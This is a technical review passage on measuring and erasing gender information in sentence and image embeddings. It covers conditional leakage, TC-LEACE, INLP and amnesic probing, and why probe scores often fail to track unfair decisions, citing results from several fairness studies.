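With adversarial training, probe accuracy on the contradiction task stopped falling at a level above 50%, and this level rose with κ. This doesn't show whether the training removed the attribute's own features completely or only partly. If κ is 0.8, the task label alone predicts the attribute with 80% accuracy, so a probe could score 80% in either case. The spuriousness score suggests that the training removed them only partly, because the score was lower than after ordinary training but clearly above zero. On both tweet tasks, adversarial training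 did not reduce the score significantly. On the contradiction task, the score rose when adversarial training started from a clean classifier.

### Gender information hidden within occupations

A chance-level score for the whole corpus can be just as misleading. In the earlier corpus, 80% of the women and 30% of the men are nurses. Suppose each embedding has an occupation number (1 for nurses, 0 for surgeons) and a gender number (1 for women, 0 for men). The average woman is at (0.8, 1) and the average man at (0.3, 0), so the difference is (0.5, 1).

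LEACE removes this difference by deleting one direction. All that remains is a single number, equivalent to occupation minus half of gender:

| Group | Occupation | Gender | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Male nurses | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Female surgeons | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Male surgeons | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average is now 0.3 for both women and men, so a fitted linear gender probe gives everyone the same score and its AUC is 0.5. But a cut-off at 0.75 perfectly separates women from men among nurses, and a cut-off at −0.25 does the same among surgeons.

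He and colleagues call this conditional leakage, meaning gender information that remains among texts with the same task label. The overall AUC of 0.5 is well below the occupation-only baseline of 0.75, so comparing the two would not have revealed the leakage either. A score above the baseline proves conditional leakage, but a lower score does not rule it out.

### Why an embedding cannot pass both linear tests

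Removing the overall difference more thoroughly does not solve the problem. He et al. prove that if gender is correlated with a two-class task label, an embedding that keeps linear information about the task cannot have equal means for women and men both overall and within each class.

Suppose women and men do have the same average embedding within each occupation. Call it m₁ for nurses and m₀ for surgeons, and let π_w and π_m be the shares of women and men who are nurses. The overall averages are

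women: m₀ + π_w(m₁ − m₀)

men: m₀ + π_m(m₁ − m₀)

The difference is β(m₁ − m₀), where β = π_w − π_m as before. It is zero only if β = 0, meaning that occupation is uncorrelated with gender, or if m₁ = m₀. If m₁ = m₀, no linear occupation probe has a lower loss than a constant guess, by the same theorem that applies to gender. If β = 0.5 and women and men are represented alike within each occupation, the mean embeddings of women and men must be half as far apart as those of nurses and surgeons.

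A stronger version covers nonlinear classifiers. If an embedding is independent of gender but still contains information about a correlated two-class task, it must contain gender information within at least one class. Even a perfect nonlinear eraser would have this problem.

Even without correlation, an overall test can miss conditional leakage. Suppose half the women and half the men are nurses, the rest are surgeons, and the embedding is 1 for female surgeons and male nurses and 0 for everyone else. The embedding alone carries no information about gender, but the embedding and occupation together determine it exactly.

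The conflict is less strict with more than two occupations. If mₖ is the shared average for occupation k, equal overall means require only that

Σₖ [P(k | woman) − P(k | man)] mₖ = 0

An embedding of 28 occupations can satisfy this by losing the contrast between occupations where women are overrepresented and those where men are, while keeping other contrasts. This complicates the results of Saillenfest and Lemberger. In one comparison with 200 dimensions left, a finer measure of the distance between women's and men's embeddings lowered gender accuracy from 64.1% to 56.8%, while occupation accuracy fell only from 70.2% to 68.5%. But 56.8% is below the 63% gender accuracy achievable from the true occupation alone. The method may have blurred the contrast between occupations, or gender information may remain within them. Only a test within each occupation could distinguish these possibilities.

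He and colleagues also predict which groups become harder to tell apart when women and men are forced to have equal overall mean scores. Suppose nurses and surgeons of the same gender are two standard deviations apart on a linear occupation score, which gives an AUC of 0.92. With β = 0.5, forcing equal means lowers the AUC to 0.76 for telling female nurses from male surgeons and raises it to 0.98 for telling male nurses from female surgeons. Pairs of the first kind, which follow the correlation between gender and occupation, are more common.

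### TC-LEACE and its results on images

He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE, which equalizes the means within each task label and leaves the overall difference alone. Let c₀ and c₁ be the covariances between the embedding and gender among surgeons and among nurses. Each points along the difference between the women's and men's averages in that occupation. The method transforms an embedding x to

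x′ = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

where μ and Σ are the overall mean and covariance of the embeddings, and P projects onto the directions Σ^(−1/2)c₀ and Σ^(−1/2)c₁. This deletes at most two directions. Fitting requires both gender and task labels, but the finished formula is the same for every text and needs neither. In the nurse and surgeon example, it deletes the gender number and keeps the occupation number.

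All the experiments used images, so they are only indirect evidence about sentence encoders. The main one used 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The two were strongly correlated (β = 0.77), about as strongly as gender and occupation among surgeons and nurses in the Bias in Bios dataset (0.76). The table gives AUCs for embeddings from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays.

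| Test | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, overall | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, within diagnoses | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, within diagnoses, linear classifier only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The first two rows use the better of a linear classifier and a neural network, chosen on validation data. After LEACE, the overall AUC for the chest tube was 0.804, below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone would give. The tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, but an auditor who compared only these two numbers would have found no extra leakage. LEACE and TC-LEACE leaked about equally within diagnoses, but the same auditor would have rated TC-LEACE as worse.

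TC-LEACE's advantage over LEACE was that it preserved more task performance. It lowered the linear diagnosis probe's AUC by only 0.042, compared with 0.176 for LEACE. Neither method stopped a neural network from detecting the tube.

TC-LEACE did not reduce leakage to a linear classifier within diagnoses either, although it is designed to. The likely cause is scarce data, since only about 100 X-rays in each fitting set showed a tube without a collapsed lung, and the embeddings have 768 dimensions. When He and colleagues fitted the formula on the embeddings they released, the linear classifier's AUCs within the two diagnoses were 0.502 and 0.483 with TC-LEACE, compared with 0.564 and 0.530 with LEACE.

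A method that uses each image's true attribute label to subtract the overall difference between groups did worse than no erasure. It raised a neural network's AUC within diagnoses from 0.877 to 0.944. Part of the overall difference comes from the diagnosis, so subtracting all of it from one group separates that group from other patients with the same diagnosis.

The second dataset, CelebA, contains celebrity photographs. He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, with four encoders. After LEACE, the AUC within task labels was still 0.860 to 0.900, mostly because of neural networks, which LEACE does not guard against. A linear classifier reached only 0.579 with CLIP embeddings. TC-LEACE helped the linear task probe mainly for strongly correlated pairs, and its average advantage across all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction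 for multiple tests.

### Surgeons and nurses in Bias in Bios

Pont and Garth provide direct evidence from text. They reduced BERT embeddings of the surgeon and nurse biographies to 128 dimensions and applied several erasers. Their leakage measure is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so 0% is chance and 100% is perfect prediction. They kept only settings where an overall linear gender probe scored below 10%, then chose those that best preserved occupation accuracy.

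Next they trained separate linear gender probes for surgeons and for nurses. In the table, TCR is their own method, which trains a small network to lower the gender probe's score while preserving the occupation probe's.

| Eraser | Gender leakage within occupations, linear | Gender leakage overall, neural | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 98.9% | 96.8% |
| LEACE | 95.1% | 98.1% | 76.6% |
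| LEOPARD | 95.0% | 98.0% | 76.6% |
| INLP | 77.6% | 93.6% | 71.7% |
| Obliviator | 86.4% | 93.4% | 75.1% |
| KRaM | 58.7% | 76.6% | 68.2% |
| TCR | 91.8% | 97.8% | 92.7% |

Every eraser passed the overall linear test, but most left gender almost as easy to predict within occupations as before. The 95.1% for LEACE corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 97.5%. LEACE also lowered occupation accuracy by 20 points here, compared with 0.2 points on the full collection. This larger drop is expected from the incompatibility result, because gender and occupation are so closely linked here. TCR preserved much more of the occupation information, but could not do so without leaking gender within occupations.

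LEOPARD and Obliviator can remove far more gender information than they do here. They look weak because Pont and Garth chose the methods' settings based on a linear test and occupation accuracy.

The lower leakage figures are harder to interpret. Pont and Garth run each biography through the probe for its occupation, then calculate one score across all the biographies. Guessing "man" for every surgeon and "woman" for every nurse would score about 76% on this measure. They trained the probes with equal weight on women and men, which discourages such guessing, but some of INLP's 77.6% could still come from it. The figures for LEACE and LEOPARD are too high to be explained this way. An AUC for each occupation would show whether INLP's figure can be.

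### Testing overall and within each occupation

These results suggest adding two comparisons to the usual gender probe:

1. Train a gender probe on the debiased embeddings of all the training texts, and calculate its AUC on the test set.
2. Calculate the occupation-only baseline. Give each test text a score equal to the share of women in its occupation in the training set, and find the AUC of these scores.
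3. Train a new gender probe within each occupation, and report its AUC with the numbers of women and men.
4. Train an occupation probe on the same embeddings, to check that the occupation information has survived.

| Overall AUC | AUC within occupations | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Above the baseline | Above 0.5 | The embeddings reveal gender beyond occupation. |
| Between 0.5 and the baseline | About 0.5 | The probe is probably detecting occupation. |
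| At or below the baseline | Above 0.5 | The overall score hides gender information within occupations. |
| About 0.5 | About 0.5 | Gender and occupation may be uncorrelated, or the embeddings may have lost occupation information. |

He and colleagues average the separate AUCs, weighting each label in proportion to its number of women times its number of men. That product grows with the square of an occupation's size, so professors would dominate the average in the full Bias in Bios collection. The separate AUCs are more informative, though imprecise for small occupations.

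A researcher can train a single probe on all the texts, giving it both the embedding and the occupation label, and compare its log loss on held-out texts with that of a probe given only the label. Any improvement measures the gender information that the embedding adds to the occupation label. However, a single linear probe uses the same gender direction for every occupation, so it can miss information that is encoded differently for nurses than for surgeons.

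Leakage within an occupation can come from pronouns or real differences in specialty as well as from stereotypes. Removing the pronouns before encoding and using narrower job categories would show how much of the score comes from pronouns and how much from specialty.

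## Studies that measure both gender encoding and unfair decisions

A lower gender-probe score does not reliably predict fairer decisions. Some debiased encoders have much lower probe scores but the same gap between women and men in a task. In one experiment, the gap almost halved although the embeddings, and therefore the probe score, did not change. The two measures agree better when the probe tests for the gender information that causes the task classifier's errors, and when researchers retrain that classifier after debiasing.

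Papers on this question call measures of a model's representations intrinsic and measures of its decisions in a task extrinsic.

### Similarity tests and errors in applications

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether reducing intrinsic bias also reduces bias in applications, as much debiasing work assumes. They knew of no earlier study that had confirmed this. They measured intrinsic bias with WEAT, the test for word embeddings that SEAT extends to sentences, so their results concern similarity scores rather than gender probes.

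They trained word2vec and fastText word embeddings and used them in coreference systems and hate-speech detectors. A coreference system works out whom a pronoun refers to, and a biased one makes more mistakes when "she" refers to a farmer than when it refers to a nurse. The bias of a hate-speech detector is the difference in its precision or recall between tweets about women and tweets about men.

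To get many levels of bias, the researchers used two methods to make the embeddings more or less biased. One removed up to 5% of the training text, dropping sentences such as "She was a talented housekeeper" to reduce the stereotype or "She was a talented analyst" to strengthen it. The other moved the trained vectors, for example pushing "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst", or the reverse. After each change, they measured WEAT and the bias of a system that used the new embeddings.

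They did this in English and Spanish for 32 combinations of task, embedding method and measures, four of which concerned migrants instead of gender. A few showed a moderately high correlation between WEAT and the bias in decisions, but most showed no correlation or a negative one.

The choice of debiasing methods makes this result more convincing. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left out methods that subtract a gender direction, because they expected those to improve WEAT scores without affecting decisions. Both methods they used also change which words are close together.

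The word lists may have weakened the correlation, though, because the researchers altered the embeddings using the WEAT words and their nearest neighbours. WEAT scores may therefore have changed more than the embeddings of the words that mattered in the tasks. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) describes a later comparison that corrected several mismatches of this kind, but it covered 19 pretrained language models, none of them debiased.

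### Description length and the retraining experiment

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, used a gender probe as well as a similarity test. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from the Bias in Bios biographies, using four versions of the training data:

- the original biographies;
- scrubbed biographies, without first names and gendered words;
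- an oversampled set, which repeats biographies until every occupation has as many women as men;
- a subsampled set, which reaches the same balance by dropping biographies.

They trained ten encoders on each version and tested them on biographies with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation. They used a linear probe and reported compression, which is higher when gender is easier to extract. The similarity test was CEAT, which combines WEAT scores over many contexts of each word.

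Orgad and colleagues then froze each fine-tuned encoder, discarded its occupation classifier and trained a new linear one on the original, unbalanced biographies. The TPR gap should stay small if debiasing had changed the encoder, but return if it had changed only the classifier.

The table gives the absolute TPR gap in percentage points, averaged over the 28 occupations. (The paper reports the sum.)

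| Training data | Compression | CEAT | TPR gap | TPR gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.22 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.29 | 7.7 | 9.3 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.22 | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.23 | 7.2 | 7.1 |

Subsampling reduced the gap most, by 2.8 points, but did not significantly change compression. After retraining, its advantage over the original data shrank to 1.1 points. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing, because much of the improvement was in the classifier and gender was still easy to extract from the encoder. Scrubbing initially reduced the gap by only 1.3 points, but its advantage grew slightly after retraining. Oversampling doubled compression, and after retraining, the encoders from oversampled data had the largest gap.

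Compression therefore ranks the four kinds of training data in the same order as the TPR gap after retraining, but not the gap before it. Across the individual encoders, compression explained 5% of the variation in the summed TPR gap before retraining and 45% after, while CEAT explained 2% before and 4% after. This supports the paper's conclusion that description-length probing is a better indicator of debiasing than the similarity test.

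The evidence is weaker than the 45% figure makes it seem. The encoders come from only four kinds of training data, so much of the correlation could reflect differences between the averages of these four groups. When the researchers repeated the experiment with DeBERTa, another language model, compression explained none of the variation before retraining and 20% after.

In a simpler experiment in the same paper, Orgad and colleagues trained only a linear occupation classifier and left the pretrained RoBERTa unchanged. The classifier trained on the original biographies had an average TPR gap of 11.0 points. The one trained on subsampled biographies had a gap of 5.8 points and slightly higher accuracy (83.1%, compared with 82.4%). Both classifiers received identical embeddings, so any gender probe would have given both systems the same score despite the difference in their TPR gaps.

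Whether superficial debiasing is a problem depends on who trains the classifier. A company that deploys the subsampled encoder together with its classifier gets the smaller gap, but someone who downloads only the encoder and trains a classifier on unbalanced data loses most of the benefit.

Orgad and colleagues also explain why subsampling did better than scrubbing before retraining. After scrubbing, a probe still predicted gender with 68.8% accuracy, compared with 90.7% without scrubbing. Among nurses, words such as "husband" and "midwife" predicted that the person was a woman, and "emergency" and "forces" that the person was a man. Such clues remain correlated with occupation after scrubbing. Subsampling removes the overall correlation between gender and occupation from the training data, so a classifier gains less by using these clues.

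### Debiased encoders with the same TPR gap

Orgad and colleagues debiased the task data and then looked at the encoder. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) instead started with debiased versions of BERT-large and ALBERT-large, fine-tuned them on two tasks and measured bias in the models' decisions. The debiasing methods were Context-Debias, Sent-Debias and counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which here means pretraining on gender-swapped text.

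Before fine-tuning, they trained a linear probe on the vectors of words with a definite gender, such as "queen" and "uncle", in natural sentences. They tested it on stereotyped words that were not in its training data, such as "nurse" and "engineer", in sentences without gendered words, so the probe measures stereotypes.

The main task was to classify biographies from Bias in Bios into 14 occupations, seven held mostly by women and seven mostly by men. Besides the TPR gap, Tokpo and colleagues measured a swap effect, the average change in the model's predicted probability when they swapped the gendered words in the test biographies.

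| Encoder | BERT: probe accuracy | BERT: TPR gap | BERT: swap effect | ALBERT: probe accuracy | ALBERT: TPR gap | ALBERT: swap effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 78% | 0.135 | 0.051 | 83% | 0.138 | 0.060 |
| Context-Debias | 62% | 0.140 | 0.051 | 63% | 0.137 | 0.062 |
| Sent-Debias | 76% | 0.132 | 0.007 | 82% | 0.145 | 0.007 |
| CDA | 75% | 0.132 | 0.047 | 63% | 0.142 | 0.063 |

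Context-Debias lowered the probe's accuracy by 16 points for BERT and 20 for ALBERT. The remaining accuracy may be close to chance, because 30 of the 51 different test words are stereotypically male, so labeling every word male would be correct for 59% of them. Yet every debiased encoder's TPR gap differed from the original encoder's by at most 0.007, well within the standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.03 across the ten test folds.

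Sent-Debias left the probe almost as accurate as before but reduced the swap effect by more than 85%. It subtracts gender directions from the sentence embedding just before classification, so replacing "she" with "he" has little effect on the result. The TPR gap stayed the same, probably because other wording in the biographies still differs between women and men. Context-Debias did best on the stereotype probe, but it improved neither the swap effect nor the TPR gap.

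Changing the task data helped somewhat more. When Tokpo and colleagues added gender-swapped copies of the training biographies, the gap fell from 0.135 to 0.122 for ordinary BERT and was 0.116 for BERT with CDA. These differences are also small relative to the variation between folds. On the second task, detecting toxic comments, swapping lowered BERT's TPR gap from 0.044 to 0.027. Without swapping, the debiased encoders had gaps of 0.047 to 0.074, all larger than ordinary BERT's.

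Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) compared a range of debiasing methods in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* and concluded that it does not. Representational fairness here means that a classifier cannot recover a protected attribute, such as gender, from the representation. Empirical fairness means that the system performs equally well for different groups.

Debiasing can make gender easier to extract from a model while the model's outputs become less stereotyped. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar tested the outputs with three benchmarks based on the probabilities a model assigns to words and sentences. After additional training with more dropout, BERT-base improved on all three, but compression in its final layer, which is higher when gender is easier to extract, rose from 23.47 to 24.63. The rise is only 5%, so it could be noise.

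The results for BERT-large show a much larger difference. Final-layer compression fell from 23.08 to 11.98 when CDA was applied during pretraining, but only to 20.34 when it was applied to the finished model. On DiFair, a benchmark of gender neutrality where 100 is ideal, the two versions scored 84.3 and 84.6, compared with 58.7 for the original model. Their outputs were about equally neutral by this measure, although gender was much easier to extract from the model that received CDA after pretraining.

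These benchmarks do not measure decisions about people. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also fine-tuned encoders to predict occupations, which greatly reduced compression, often below the level of a randomly initialized model. They suggest that much of the bias in fine-tuned systems may come from the classifier, but they did not measure the TPR gap. In Orgad and colleagues' results, compression fell similarly, from 10.12 before fine-tuning on the original biographies to 4.12 after. The decisions improved modestly, with an average TPR gap of 11.0 points for the frozen encoder and 8.5 for the fine-tuned one.

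### INLP and the TPR gap

INLP provides the clearest case in which removing gender information made a text classifier's decisions fairer. Ravfogel and colleagues represented 393,423 biographies in three ways, applied INLP to these representations and trained a new linear occupation classifier on the result, without fine-tuning the encoders.

| Representation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | RMS TPR gap before | RMS TPR gap after |
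|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| fastText | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

For BERT, the RMS gap fell by almost half, and occupation accuracy fell by 5.7 percentage points. The correlation between an occupation's TPR gap and its share of women fell from 0.883 to 0.470.

A nonlinear probe would have made this method look worse than it is. Iskander and colleagues' neural network could still predict gender after INLP, but the occupation classifier here is linear and cannot use gender information in the same way.

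INLP also had an advantage over ordinary erasure in this experiment. In each round, Ravfogel and colleagues trained the gender classifier on biographies from one randomly chosen occupation to reduce conditional leakage. The TPR gap compares women and men with the same occupation, so this version of INLP removes gender differences within occupations, where the gap arises.

Some of the improvement could come from general damage to BERT's 768-dimensional embeddings, because INLP used 300 gender classifiers. In the word-count results, however, accuracy rose while the gap fell by 39%, which makes damage less likely to be the full explanation.

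INLP can reduce accuracy much more when the attribute and the task label are strongly correlated. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this for race by predicting the sentiment of tweets and varying the share of positive tweets by Black authors. At 50%, INLP lowered the TPR gap from 0.19 to 0.16 and accuracy from 76% to 75%. At 80%, it lowered the gap from 0.45 to 0.15 and accuracy from 84% to 67%. The researchers say that INLP may correlate with fairness measures but is not designed to guarantee them.

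### Encoded information and used information

An embedding can encode gender without the occupation classifier using it. In the experiment that left RoBERTa unchanged, subsampling changed only the classifier's weights, so the TPR gap shrank while gender stayed just as easy to predict.

Amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests whether a model uses a property. It goes like this:

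1. Measure how well the model performs its task.
2. Delete the property from the model's representations with INLP, until a linear probe can no longer predict it.
3. Measure the performance again.
4. Delete the same number of random directions from the original representations, and compare the damage.

If deleting the property lowers performance no more than deleting random directions does, the experiment gives no evidence that the model relied on the property. A further control is to give the model the property's labels after the deletion and retrain its later layers. If performance recovers, the drop probably came from removing the property.

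Elazar and colleagues applied the method to linguistic properties, such as part of speech, and measured the effect on BERT's predictions of missing words. They found no correlation between how accurately a probe predicts a property and how much BERT's performance drops when that property is removed.

The same test would work for gender if researchers measured the TPR gap as well as accuracy. They would have to keep the occupation classifier fixed, because a retrained classifier might find other features that produce the same gap. Ravfogel and colleagues ran a similar test on biographies, but they retrained the classifier and did not include a comparison with random directions in their main results.

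Even a complete amnesic test can mislead when gender is correlated with occupation. Kumar and colleagues showed that INLP may then delete occupation information along with gender. The random-direction control would not reveal this, because random directions are unlikely to contain as much occupation information as the deleted ones. Swapping the gendered words in the text avoids the problem but only tests whether the model uses stated gender.

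### Two studies outside text

Two 2026 studies of tabular data and images measured the same relationship more systematically than most work on text. Their evidence about sentence encoders is indirect, but their mathematics applies to any embedding.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, argue that making a representation independent of an attribute such as sex or race can make decisions less fair. Independence guarantees demographic parity, which means that a classifier gives a positive prediction to the same share of each group, but this forces errors when the true share of positive cases differs between groups. They used five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks.

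Let π₀ and π₁ be the shares of the two groups that truly belong to the positive class, and e₀ and e₁ the classifier's error rates in those groups. Under demographic parity,

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

To see why, suppose that 80% of women and 30% of men in a corpus are nurses, and that a classifier labels the same share q of each group as nurses. It must misclassify at least |0.8 − q| of the women and |0.3 − q| of the men. These two error rates add up to at least 0.5 for any q. The classifier could misclassify a quarter of each group, or half the men and none of the women.

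Parikh and colleagues compared ordinary training with two kinds of alignment. Overall alignment makes the groups' representations similar across the whole dataset, while within-class alignment makes them similar only among people with the same true label. To widen the differences between groups, they removed half the positive examples from one group. Each probe score below is the AUC for predicting the attribute with the best of several linear and nonlinear probes. The error-rate gap compares the groups' true and false positive rates.

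| Dataset and training | Probe, overall | Probe, within class | Parity gap | Error-rate gap | Task AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census, ordinary | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Dutch census, overall alignment | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Dutch census, within-class alignment | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Adult income, ordinary | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
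| Adult income, overall alignment | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Adult income, within-class alignment | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| X-rays (edema), ordinary | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| X-rays (edema), overall alignment | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| X-rays (edema), within-class alignment | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.83 |

On the Dutch census data, overall alignment lowered the overall probe score almost to chance and nearly eliminated the parity gap, but it increased the error-rate gap from 0.05 to 0.31. Within-class alignment left the overall probe score at 0.68 and reduced the error-rate gap to 0.03. A researcher who wanted equal error rates but compared only overall probe scores would have chosen the model with overall alignment, which had the larger error-rate gap.

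Overall alignment widened the error-rate gap on four of the five tabular datasets but narrowed it on the fifth and on both X-ray tasks. In theory, an informative classifier cannot have both perfect parity and perfectly equal error rates when the groups' true shares differ, but alignment can still reduce the gap in a model that starts with a large one.

Within-class alignment reduced the error-rate gap in six of the seven tasks. A probe within each class is therefore the better guide to error rates, although its score does not determine the size of the gap. With ordinary training, the probe scored 0.99 on the income data, where the error-rate gap was 0.28, and 0.98 on the edema X-rays, where the gap was 0.10.

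In *FAIRSPLIT*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) reduced the parity gap in image classification without making gender harder to predict. Their method divides the coordinates of an embedding into two sets, the Fair Space and the Sensitive Space. The classifier uses only the Fair Space, and training penalizes statistical dependence between that space and the sensitive attribute.

One task was to predict whether a celebrity photograph had the label "attractive", with gender as the sensitive attribute. FairSplit reduced the parity gap from 52.8 to 18.3 percentage points and the TPR gap from 36.8 to 2.6, while average precision fell from 84.5% to 80.4%. A linear gender probe on the classifier's input had a balanced accuracy of 85.7% with ordinary training and 88.2% with FairSplit. The increase is about the size of the variation between runs, but the probe's accuracy clearly did not drop much.

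Predicting wavy hair from frozen CLIP features gave the opposite result. With FairSplit, the linear probe's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 64.4%, while the parity gap fell only from 35.4 to 26.6 points. Judged by probe accuracy, FairSplit worked far better on wavy hair than on attractiveness, but it reduced the parity gap much less.

The paper's theorem suggests a reason. For a linear classifier, it bounds the difference between the groups' average scores:

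difference ≤ c · B · √(K · d) · √HSIC

Here c depends on the group sizes, B is the classifier's largest weight, K is the number of classes, d is the number of coordinates in the Fair Space, and HSIC measures the covariance between those coordinates and the sensitive attribute. This covariance shrinks when the gender differences get smaller in absolute terms. A probe can offset this with larger weights, so it may still predict gender accurately from small but consistent differences that barely affect the task classifier's scores.

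Other methods in the study also cut the parity gap without hiding the attribute. On the Adult income data, DRAlign, which aligns a network's intermediate computations across groups, reduced the parity gap from 19.4 to 0.7 points. A linear probe still predicted the attribute with 72.1% accuracy, compared with 71.7% after ordinary training. But DRAlign made decisions much less fair by another measure, increasing the TPR gap from 9.3 to 34.2 points.

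### Why the studies disagree

Orgad and colleagues also tested coreference, with RoBERTa as the encoder, and the results differed sharply from those for occupation prediction. In coreference, compression explained 82% of the variation in the accuracy gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences before retraining and 71% after. In occupation prediction, it explained 5% of the variation in the TPR gap before retraining and 45% after.

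The most likely reason is that the two probes measure different things. In the coreference experiment, the probe used sentences with masked pronouns to predict whether an occupation word is stereotypically male or female. An association between occupations and gender could directly cause the errors the researchers counted. In the biographies, the probe predicted the person's gender, which a pronoun often reveals whether or not the encoder associates surgeons with men.

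The coreference correlation may mostly reflect a single contrast between training with and without gender-swapped sentences. Two of the four training strategies added these sentences, which reduced compression from about 2.0 to 1.5 and the accuracy gap from about 7 points to 2.4.

A mismatch of this kind could also explain Tokpo and colleagues' results. Their probe tested stereotypes in single words, but their classifier made decisions about whole biographies with names and pronouns. They also ran the probe before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning could have restored gender information that Context-Debias had removed. Running the probe again on the fine-tuned encoders would show whether it did. Ravfogel and colleagues avoided this problem with INLP because they trained only a linear classifier after the erasure.

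The choice of fairness measure can change the result even within one experiment. Orgad and colleagues found that compression explained 35% of the variation in the false positive rate gap before retraining and 5% after, the reverse of their main pattern. They also measured the correlation between an occupation's TPR gap and its share of women. This measure's relationship with compression disappeared when they took the share of women from US labour statistics instead of the training data.

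Some of the disagreement may come only from imprecise estimates. Tokpo and colleagues' four versions of BERT had TPR gaps between 0.132 and 0.140, a range much smaller than the variation between test folds. Large changes in the probe score did not produce large changes in the gap, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest relationship.

An experiment could separate these explanations by using one set of encoders with many levels of debiasing. Researchers would probe each encoder for stated gender and for stereotypes within each occupation. They would also measure the TPR gap with the original classifier, a retrained classifier and a fully fine-tuned model.
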